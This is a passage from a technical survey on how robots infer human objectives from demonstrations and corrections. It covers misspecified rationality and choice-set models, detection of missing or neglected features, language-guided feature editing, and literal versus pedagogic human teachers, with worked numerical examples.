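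The other is the person's belief about what their actions will cause. An objective might give 100 points when a gripper holds on to a wet glass and deduct 400 for dropping it. The average score is zero if the gripper succeeds 80% of the time, and 5 points if it succeeds 81% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that either kind of error, however small, can lead the robot to infer an objective whose ranking is unrelated to that of the true one.

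Hong and colleagues show that the policy gap is at most proportional to the error in γ. This does not contradict the examples above, because the proof requires strong log-concavity, which rules out their reward functions. If adding a bonus and a matching penalty leaves behaviour unchanged, many different reward functions fit equally well, and the condition fails. The proportional bound can also be too loose to be useful. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, as in the gridworlds, mistaking γ for 0.97 gives a bound of 500 on the policy gap.

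The pessimistic results describe the worst case, in which a single pair of troublesome reward functions can break the guarantee. Few people have objectives like the one that values a doorway at 900 points on the way in and −1,000 on the way out. Designers can exclude such objectives by allowing only a few sensible features, but this works only if the true objective is among those that remain. Skalse and Abate also point out that a robot could do well most of the time if true objectives tend to be simple and the robot prefers simple explanations.

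How much a wrong objective matters also depends on its use. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a false objective may be acceptable if engineers only use it to help a robot imitate somebody, but is a much more serious problem if the robot has to act on it in a new place. Their 2022 analysis shows that none of the standard models can guarantee the right behaviour once the effects of actions change, even if the human model is correct. They recommend examining learned reward functions carefully before relying on them, and combining demonstrations with other sources of data.

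### Options the person never had

A robot can have the right β and γ and still be wrong about the choice set, the options the person could have chosen from. Suppose someone uses a weak joystick that can move a mug at most 5 cm away from a laptop. They care about the laptop, so they move the mug the full 5 cm. The robot assumes they could have moved it up to 30 cm, so it infers that they hardly care about the laptop.

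Suppose the robot assumes the person can choose a clearance of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 30 cm, and it sees them choose 5 cm. It compares two hypotheses with equal priors, that the person gains 1 point for every 5 cm of clearance and that they don't care about clearance. With β = 1, a person who cares would choose 5 cm only 0.4% of the time, compared with 14% for one who doesn't, so the robot's belief that they care falls from 50% to 3%. If the robot had known that the only options were 0 and 5 cm, its belief would have risen to 59%.

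More demonstrations make the error worse. After three identical ones, a robot that knows the person's true options is 76% sure that the person cares, while a robot that doesn't know them is practically certain that the person doesn't care. The human model is too wrong for the guarantee from log-concavity to help. It gives almost all of its probability to movements the person cannot make, and the policy gap is about 5.1.

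A person's options can also be limited by what they notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never notice the cheaper one with dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging and higher prices.

### Which errors about the options do least harm?

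Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the assumed options relate to the true ones, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They tested each class on 24 randomly generated cases in gridworlds with lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to them, and the robot inferred from it how much they minded lava and long journeys.

The last column shows average regret, which here means the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true options. A negative value means the mistake happened to help.

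| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Typical effect on the robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of nearly 25. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had. With the weak joystick, this would happen if the robot assumed that the person could choose any clearance from 5 to 30 cm. The person's choice of 5 cm would be the smallest clearance in that set, so the robot would conclude that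 they want the mug close to the laptop.

The results in the first two rows are opposite because, if the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the true and assumed sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if both versions are equally likely. But mistakes in real robots are rarely so balanced. For example, a robot that always assumes its users are skilled will make the same kind of mistake with every novice.

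Another test used a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava. So their best demonstration was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed they had rejected the safer route, and the regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming the person has too many options rather than too few. This makes the disastrous last class less likely, and does no harm on average if the person can choose the best option. A robot can also detect some of its own mistakes. If the person does something outside the assumed set, the set is wrong, and the robot should fall back on a safe policy.

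### Giving people credit for what they cannot show

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite, because they are concerned with people who struggle to control an assistive arm. If the person always chooses the best option available, a robot that assumes they had too many options can at worst become certain of the wrong objective, while one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing. In the extreme case, the robot considers only the demonstration itself, which every objective explains equally well.

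The advice conflicts less than it seems to. In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, assuming too many options helped slightly on average when the person could demonstrate the best option, but led to an average regret of 0.23 when they couldn't. These averages come from small samples with a wide spread, but the second average fits Jonnavittula and Losey's warning about people with limited control. The experiments can't show whether assuming too few options would have been better for those people, because when the robot considers only options the person has, the person can always choose the best option in both the robot's set and their own. The argument for assuming few options with someone limited by their body or joystick therefore rests on Jonnavittula and Losey's work.

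The studies disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that extra options make a robot overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues usually observed the reverse. The proof assumes that people choose perfectly and that no options tie, so an extra option can only rule out more objectives. If people make random errors, an extra option can also weaken the leading hypothesis and leave the robot less sure.

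A robot can't rely on the person to show everything they can do, because people trying to teach a task avoid bad demonstrations. If somebody with β = 5 can either tilt a mug or turn it over completely, the chance that they turn it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives from each demonstration in three ways. It adds small random deviations, as if the person's hand had slipped. It looks for a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands, and for one in which the commands change less often. In the laptop example, these alternatives might have clearances of 0 to 4 cm. The robot treats the person's 5 cm as better than all of them, so it infers that the person wants more clearance. The robot isn't limited by the joystick, so it can then choose a wider path than the person could show.

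Ten students tested this method with a seven-jointed arm and a two-axis joystick. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker precisely and carry coffee upright. The researchers made each task difficult to demonstrate. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. Given three to five demonstrations per task, the robot using this method inferred more accurate weights and had lower regret than a robot that copied people's faults because it assumed they could demonstrate anything. It also did better than a robot that used only random deviations as alternatives. Participants preferred it to both.

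The researchers made sure that people in the study couldn't demonstrate what they wanted, so the study shows that the method helps in that case. The results don't show what happens with an expert who could have kept the mug 30 cm away but chose 5 cm because they also wanted a short path. The wide paths that expert rejected are the best evidence of how they weigh clearance against directness, and a robot that leaves those paths out of the choice set discards that evidence. The method also has settings that control how simple the alternatives are, and Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that designers may have to tune them for each environment.

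## What happens when a person cares about something the robot does not represent or was not shown?

A robot may be unable to represent what a person wants even if it has accurate models of how they behave and which options they had. Its objective is a weighted sum of features a designer has listed. If someone wants a hot mug kept away from their body, and no feature measures the mug's distance from people, no choice of weights will describe their objective.

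In other cases the robot represents the feature, but the person's teaching neglects it. Someone guiding a robot arm across a cluttered table has to keep the mug upright, steer around a laptop and stay clear of people at once, and may do only the first two carefully. The demonstrations then give the robot almost no evidence about staying clear of people, even though it could represent the right objective.

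If a feature is missing, the robot needs a new way to measure behaviour. If the robot can already measure the feature but has neglected it, it needs better evidence about that feature.

### A push credited to the wrong feature

Suppose the only feature a robot knows is a mug's clearance from a laptop, and the feature's weight starts at 0. The person pushes the mug away from their body, which also happens to increase its clearance from the laptop by 0.1. With α = 1, the standard correction update raises the weight to 0.1, so the robot learns to avoid the laptop even though the person wasn't thinking about the laptop.

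The next day, the laptop is on the far side of the mug's path. The robot swings the mug away from the laptop and towards the person, who pushes it back. The push brings the mug closer to the laptop, so the weight falls again. The weight can keep rising and falling without the robot learning what the person wants.

Bayes' rule only divides belief among the objectives on the robot's list, so it can't show that the person's objective is missing from the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, therefore propose that the robot also use the rationality coefficient β to estimate whether any of those objectives explains what the person did. If a person carefully pursues an objective the robot cannot express, their actions will look erratic under every objective on the list, so a low β can be a sign of a missing feature.

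### How the robot notices the gap

In the mug example, path A scores 1 on clearance and 0 on directness, and path B scores 0 on clearance and 1 on directness. Suppose there is also a path C, a long detour that keeps the mug away from the person's body, and the person picks it. Path C scores 0 on directness and happens to score 0.4 on clearance.

A robot with β fixed at 5 gives this choice a probability of 4.7% if the laptop matters and 0.7% if the short way matters. The choice is unlikely under both hypotheses, but only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the robot's belief, so it becomes 88% sure that the laptop matters.

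Now suppose the robot initially considers β = 0 and β = 5 equally likely. At β = 0, each path has a probability of 33% whatever the person wants, which fits the choice of C much better than β = 5 does. The robot becomes 93% sure that β is 0, and its belief that the laptop matters rises only from 50% to 53%.

Bobu and colleagues applied this calculation to demonstrations in 2020, with many more objectives and values of β. They fixed the overall size of the weights, because β would otherwise have no definite meaning. When β is low for every objective, a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what they meant, while a robot doing its own task could ignore the input and continue.

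The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond to a push while it is moving, so for corrections they use a shortcut. Since pushing takes effort, a person who wants to change a known feature should push in roughly the direction that changes it most easily. The robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

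β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much they mind the effort. Suppose k = 2 and λ = 1, and the person pushes the mug 3 units away from their body and 1 unit away from the laptop. Pushing it only the 1 unit away from the laptop would have changed the clearance as much, so β̂ = 2 / (2 · (10 − 1)) = 0.11. If they had pushed it 1 unit away from the laptop and only 0.3 units away from their body, β̂ would have been 11.

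The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that its known features explain the push, and scales the usual update by it:

w_new = w + α · p · (φ(corrected) − φ(planned))

If p is 0.1, the push that raised the laptop's weight by 0.1 raises it by 0.01 instead. The robot estimates β separately for each feature because people tend to change several features by accident.

### Tests with a robot arm

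Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate a task by guiding a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot represented three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct objective with high confidence. When they instead tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot assigned low values of β to all its objectives and favoured none.

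The method failed when a feature the robot already represented happened to fit the demonstrations. With a different starting position, some of the demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person also kept it well away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot confidently inferred that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took a short path, and the robot detected that it couldn't explain those demonstrations. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, but it still favoured the explanation that people wanted to avoid the laptop.

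A low β can also be a false alarm. In another group of demonstrations, people kept the cup close to the table, and the robot did have a feature for that. The feature added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration would have lowered the cup at once. Most people lowered it gradually, and a single demonstration wasn't enough for the robot to infer with confidence what they wanted, though all 12 together were. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the designer's version of a feature differs from theirs.

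To test β̂ on pushes, the researchers had another 12 people push the arm to correct its height above the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They analysed the same pushes several times, varying the features on the robot's list. β̂ was close to 0 when the relevant feature was missing and significantly higher when it was included. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

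Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. It carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and it represented the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less during learning. When the feature was represented, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a small disadvantage of estimating β when the robot represented the feature.

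Scaling down the update protects what the robot has already learned, but the person still doesn't get what they asked for. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot detects that a feature is missing but doesn't learn it, and that a single correction provides too little data to identify it. Giving the robot a richer list of features makes missing ones less common but harder to detect, because a flexible model can explain almost any single input by treating the mismatch as noise.

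### Teaching the robot one new feature

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask for data about that feature alone. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the person responds with feature traces, short movements along which the new feature steadily rises or falls. To teach closeness to the body, they could start with the mug next to their chest and move the robot's arm away, then do the same from their elbow and shoulder.

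A neural network learns to map the robot's state to a value for the new feature. It learns from comparisons between every pair of states in a trace, using the Boltzmann-rational model with the feature's value in place of the reward. In a trace that moves away from the body, each state should have a higher value than any later one. A trace of ten states gives 45 comparisons, so a few traces can be enough. Training also encourages similar values at the start of every trace, and similar values at the end, so that all the traces share one scale. The robot then adds the feature to its list and learns the weight from corrections as before.

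A new demonstration mixes everything the person cares about, so the robot has to work out which part is new. Teaching the missing feature separately avoids this problem. A follow-up paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), reports that learning the missing feature first gave a reward that carried over better to new situations than training a deep network directly on the robot's raw state and known features. Participants taught good features and found the procedure intuitive. The same approach works before the robot starts a task, with the person teaching each feature in turn and then giving demonstrations that show how to combine them.

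To teach a robot a missing feature with a feature trace, the person has to know which feature is missing and be able to vary it without varying others. Moving an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a lamp, a cup and the edge of the table. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends feature traces so that the person moves an object instead of the robot. If they slide the laptop away while the robot's motion stays the same, only the laptop can explain the change.

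### Editing the features through language

It is often easier to name a feature than to act it out. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A system called FLEX then uses a language model, GPT-4o, to edit the robot's list of features in three steps:

1. It adds a feature if the existing ones don't cover the complaint. The language model names the feature and writes the code that measures it, in this case distance from the laptop.
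2. It generalises features that are too narrow. The model infers that the person wants to protect electronics, and widens the new feature to include phones.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

FLEX uses language only to decide which features matter. The robot still learns their weights from demonstrations.

The developers compared FLEX with ALGAE, which only adds features, and with a method that starts from a long list of features and only removes them. They also tried asking the language model for a new list in a single step. The table shows the results in seven simulated navigation scenarios, each needing a different combination of edits. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst.

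| Edits the scenario needed | FLEX | Only adding (ALGAE) | Only removing | One request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

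Irrelevant features do harm because they may correlate with demonstrations by chance, and the robot then gives them weight. The problem gets worse as corrections accumulate. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the developers gave five corrections in a row and changed the objects on the table between corrections. FLEX learned the objective after one or two corrections and retained it, while the other methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features or overfitted to the latest scene.

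Twelve people then typed their own corrections for three of the methods, not including the single request. They rated FLEX significantly better than ALGAE at performing the task, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended effects. They rated it significantly better than the method that only removes features only at understanding what they meant. The participants watched a simulation because some of the other methods moved the arm erratically. The developers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the objective.

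These tests favour FLEX in two ways. The developers designed the scenarios to require all three kinds of edit, so the results don't show how often ordinary corrections require them. They also chose objectives that most people would share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from tissues. They acknowledge that a language model's common sense may fail for unusual preferences. If someone is protecting a laptop only because it is borrowed, widening the feature to all electronics would make the robot detour needlessly around that person's own phone.

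FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about the weights. "Stay even further away from the laptop" refers to a feature the robot already has and implies that it should have more weight, but FLEX uses only the reference to the feature. Some features are hard to put into words, especially in fast tasks or with soft objects such as cloth, and physical traces may be a better way to teach them.

### Finding the features that a person neglected

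Even a complete list of features doesn't help if nobody has shown the robot how to treat them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent uneven teaching by giving each feature i its own β:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · wᵢ · φᵢ(ξ))

If βᵢ is 0, the person paid no attention to feature i, and the demonstrations contain no information about its weight wᵢ. The same demonstrations would result if wᵢ were 0 and the person didn't care about the feature. A robot that treats every feature as equally well taught will therefore conclude that the person doesn't care about feature i.

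Merker and colleagues use the variation between demonstrations to detect features the person may have neglected. Someone who is careful about a feature keeps its value similar each time. If a person keeps a cup within two degrees of upright in all five demonstrations, but passes the laptop at distances of 5, 12, 22, 30 and 40 cm, they were probably controlling the angle and not the distance.

Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs a baseline for each one. The researchers simulate demonstrators who each care about a different set of features, and record how much every feature varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when they don't. Suppose the observed variation in distance from the laptop is nine times as likely if the person neglected that distance as if they attended to it. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they neglected it is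 90%. The robot makes this calculation for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.

The number of possible feature sets grows from 16 with four features to over a million with 20. Irrelevant features also vary widely, and asking about them would waste the person's time. Merker and colleagues therefore first use a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove the features that a typical person wouldn't consider important for the task.

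However, a feature can vary little even when the person did not teach it carefully. If the laptop always stands in the same distant corner, its distance from the cup may hardly vary, although the person never thought about it. The method could then miss the feature that most needs attention.

### Asking for new demonstrations

Once the robot has identified a neglected feature, it names the feature in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. Because the person is now thinking about the feature, the new demonstrations can show whether they had overlooked it or don't care about it. When the robot learns from all the demonstrations together, it assumes a low β for the neglected feature in the original ones and a high β in the new ones, and the reverse for the other features.

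In simulations of an arm carrying coffee, the robot received ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones. Asking about the features it had identified generally worked better than asking about random features, whether the simulated person had neglected one feature or two. The benefit was smaller when the neglected feature was height above the table, because demonstrations that did well on the other three features already tended to keep the cup low.

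Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations on 12 people with a real robot arm. In one condition the robot named the neglected feature, in another it first showed the path it would take, and in a third it only asked for more demonstrations. The researchers measured how much the quality of the paths the robot would choose changed, as a share of the range from the worst path to the best. Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed its path and by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations.

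That improvement is small, and better demonstrations may not be the main reason for it. The robot used separate values of β only in the explanation condition. Without them, the robot also got slightly worse in that condition, by 0.017. When the researchers used them in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about what people had concentrated on, which in practice the robot has only if it has directed their attention.

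The explanations changed how people taught. Most reported concentrating on the named feature, and the remaining features varied more than in the other conditions. People who had only seen the robot's path often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong. But explanations didn't significantly reduce the effort of teaching. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the path, and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred the path said it gave them something concrete to fix.

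### Asking better questions instead

If the robot asks for more demonstrations, the person has to repeat a task they have already struggled with. *Asking Smarter Questions* has the robot follow up with comparisons instead. A robot usually chooses comparisons for their information gain, based on what it learned from the demonstrations. But what it learned includes false conclusions about the neglected features.

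Suppose a person wants the mug kept away from them, but their demonstrations happened to carry it close, and the robot now assigns odds of 20 to 1 that they want it close. If β = 1 and the two paths in each question differ in reward by 1, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true preference by exp(1), or about 2.7. Three correct answers only bring the robot back to even odds. If it had started from even odds, the same three answers would have made it 95% sure of the true preference.

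The informed prior removes this disadvantage. The robot first summarises its belief about the weights as a normal distribution, then treats each group of features differently. The table shows an example with made-up numbers, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

| Feature | How the person taught it | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight in the informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Well | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
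| Distance from the person | Neglected it | −0.3 ± 0.1 | Any value equally likely |
| Distance from an apple | Irrelevant to the task | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.05 |

The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its conclusion about the person, and assumes the apple hardly matters. Most of its uncertainty is now about distance from the person, so the ordinary information-gain rule selects pairs of paths that differ in that distance.

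The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, one with coffee and one with an arm carrying a utensil near a stove. They tried every choice of one or two neglected features. On average, the informed prior gave 13.0% more reward than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated person had neglected both their distance from the utensil and whether it pointed at them.

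A version that only shrank the irrelevant weights gained less, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good evidence. In the simulations, it then started at a disadvantage and needed answers to replace that evidence.

### Directing a person's attention

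The robot can also tell the person which feature to consider when comparing two paths, and then treat each answer as evidence about that feature alone. In the simulations, this worked well for the first few questions, but when there was only one neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined. When the robot named the feature but did not use the informed prior, its performance levelled off below that of standard questioning.

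The decline happens because the answers contain no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. The method limits the sum of the squared weights to 1, so when one weight grows, the others may have to shrink. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.6 for distance from the person. If repeated questions about the person push the second weight up to 0.9, the first can be at most √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. The robot then gives too little weight to distance from the laptop, even though the person had taught it that preference correctly.

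In a study with 12 people, the informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned objective after ten questions, and they reinforced each other. The researchers gave the robot the correct classification of features as well-taught, neglected or irrelevant, so it didn't have to detect the neglected ones. The study therefore doesn't show how well the whole system works when some features are misclassified.

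With real people, explanations helped after ten questions, but the simulations showed a decline. One possible reason is that a simulated person can weigh every feature in every comparison without guidance, while a real person has limited attention and gains more from being told where to look.

When questions came with explanations, participants found them easier to answer, found their purpose clearer, and reported a lower workload. Comparisons had an average physical effort rating of 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for the demonstrations in the earlier study, but overall workload did not differ significantly between the two studies.

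However, participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations, or feel that these helped them express what the robot needed to learn. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked deciding how to balance the features. The researchers suggest starting with the neglected feature and gradually asking people to consider more of the objective, but they have not tested when to make that change or whether new instructions would confuse people.

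## Should a robot assume that people are teaching it?

When a robot asks a person for another demonstration, the person knows it is trying to learn from them and may do the task differently. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug past a laptop, for example, might keep the mug much farther from the laptop than they would on their own. This person is pedagogic, because they act to show the robot what the objective is, while a literal person acts only to achieve it.

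The usual model of demonstrations assumes that people show the robot what they want without exaggerating to teach it. A robot that uses this model will take the wide swing around the laptop literally, and may conclude that the person cares about the laptop more than they do. If the robot instead assumes that it is being taught, it can learn more from each demonstration, but it may infer lessons that the person didn't intend.

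### How showing differs from doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared how people act when doing a task and when showing it to someone else, in two online experiments with about 60 people each. In the first, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others also had to show a partner which goal it was. Several routes were equally short, but some took longer to reveal which goal the person was heading for. For two of the goals, people who were showing chose the clearer route an average of 1.8 times out of three, compared with 1.1 for those only doing the task.

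In the second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of two points per step, which gave eight possible reward functions. Everybody knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own route. People in the showing group also earned a bonus based on how well a partner could do on a different grid after watching them.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing how to do it went out of their way to cross several safe colours and sometimes looped back over them. They revisited squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times in the other group. Crossing safe tiles carried no penalty. Someone guiding a heavy robot arm might make fewer detours, because each one would take effort.

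Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. The algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from the routes people took when showing, so good teaching can help a robot even when its algorithm doesn't account for it.

### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why people would teach a robot. In their game, now often called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, but only the person knows the reward function. The rules don't require the person to teach, but the person gains by being informative because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

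In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and the robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. A literal person makes two staples, because two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00.

- If the person makes two staples, a literal robot infers that a paperclip is worth something between 0 and 0.5. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9.
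- If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they value both equally. It makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. The same reasoning applies whenever they value a paperclip at between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people do whatever is best on their own turn therefore gives them a reason to do something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert demonstrations.

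### What a robot can read into a demonstration

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know whether people are teaching it. In their example, a robot watches somebody walk to a place they can reach equally well over grass or pavement. Pavement is known to be fine, and the robot has to learn whether grass is too.

If walking on the grass is forbidden, both literal and pedagogic walkers use the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal walker uses the grass and the pavement equally often, but a pedagogic walker always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

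Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that grass is fine, and the person uses the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that the walker is literal, calculates

P(grass is fine) = (0.5 · 0.5) / (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic robot, which some researchers call pragmatic, assumes that the walker is teaching it. It infers that the walker would have crossed the grass if they could, so its belief falls to 0.

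The table shows how each robot does if grass really is fine half the time. The error is the average squared difference between the robot's belief and the truth, which is 1 if grass is fine and 0 if it isn't. The last row describes a robot that considers both kinds of walker equally likely.

| The robot assumes the walker is | Belief that grass is fine, after seeing pavement | Error with literal walkers | Error with pedagogic walkers |
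|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Pedagogic | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Either | 1/5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

When walking on the grass is fine and the walker isn't trying to teach, a robot that assumes the walker is teaching is certain of the wrong conclusion half the time. Failing to recognize teaching does less harm, because it only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

### Which mismatch is worse?

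Milli and Dragan prove that the mismatches have the same order in every game with a shared payoff. Let U(H, R) be the payoff for person H and robot R, with subscripts L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(H_P, R_P) ≥ U(H_P, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_P)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to that person.
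2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one, because teaching is an improving response to that robot.
3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is the best response to that person.

The assumption about the robot is demanding because the robot must have an exact model of the person it expects and respond perfectly to that model. The assumption about the person is weaker, since they can teach badly as long as a literal robot does no worse with their teaching than without it. The person and the robot are also assumed to share a payoff, which excludes people who gain by misleading the robot.

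The ranking alone doesn't show which robot to build. The two mismatched pairs differ in the person as well as the robot, and some of the better pair's advantage comes from having a person who teaches, but a designer can choose only the robot. In the grass example, assuming that people teach reduces the error by 0.06 with pedagogic walkers and increases it by 0.08 with literal ones, so the assumption reduces the average error only if more than 60% of walkers teach. In another task, the reduction could be larger than the increase and the ranking would still hold.

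### A test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions a participant had been given. They took the human models from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) and used the settings that best matched these demonstrations. In the pedagogic model, a person maximises the ordinary reward plus a bonus for every step that raises a literal robot's belief in the true reward function.

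The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theory predicted. But the literal robot guessed correctly slightly more often than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching. That difference was not significant, though the theory had predicted that the pedagogic robot would do better.

The pedagogic robot did do better than the literal one when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem must be that real people teach differently from the model. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach. The literal model better described 90% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those asked to teach.

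When the researchers simulated a group in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This supports their explanation but also shows that it is incomplete, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is less affected by them.

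A model in which people switch between teaching and acting fitted the demonstrations much better than a model of either behavior alone, but using this mixture did not improve the pedagogic robot's guesses. In the grass example, a robot that considers both possibilities has a lower average error if half the walkers teach, but that calculation relies on exact models of both kinds of walker.

People seem to cope better with this uncertainty. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) had new participants watch the coloured-tile demonstrations and judge which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task rather than just doing it. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14.

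So most of the benefit came from how the demonstrator behaved, which a literal observer can also use. The researchers found no sign that the instruction worked less well when the demonstrator had not been teaching. The pedagogic robot's difficulties may therefore come more from its particular model of teaching than from the idea that people teach.

### Why better predictions can lead to worse inferences

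Trying to fix the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people can make it perform worse, as Milli and Dragan show with a small numerical example. Adapted to the mug, the example has nine people and three paths: a wide one, a direct one over the laptop and one in between.

| What the person wants | Wide path | Middling path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect the laptop (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
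| The short way (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Robot 1's model matches these frequencies exactly. Robot 2's model has the second row backwards, so it expects people who want the short way to take the middling path two thirds of the time. Its predictions are worse, but this doesn't matter when somebody takes the direct path, because only people who want the short way do that.

Only the middling path is ambiguous. Two of the three people who took it wanted the short way. Starting from an even prior, robot 1 assigns that preference a probability of 1/2, while robot 2 assigns it 2/3, which matches the actual share. Robot 2 therefore makes the better inference, even though it is worse at prediction.

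The example relies on a mistaken prior, since two thirds of these people want the short way. If both robots started with the correct prior, robot 1 would correctly give the short way a probability of 2/3 after seeing the middling path, while robot 2 would overestimate it at 4/5. But the warning still applies to real models, which are never exact. A model can score well by predicting many actions that reveal nothing about the objective, while getting the few revealing ones wrong. Similarly, in Shah and colleagues' experiments on learning biases, the version that predicted people best learned almost nothing useful about what they wanted.

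### What a robot gains when people do teach

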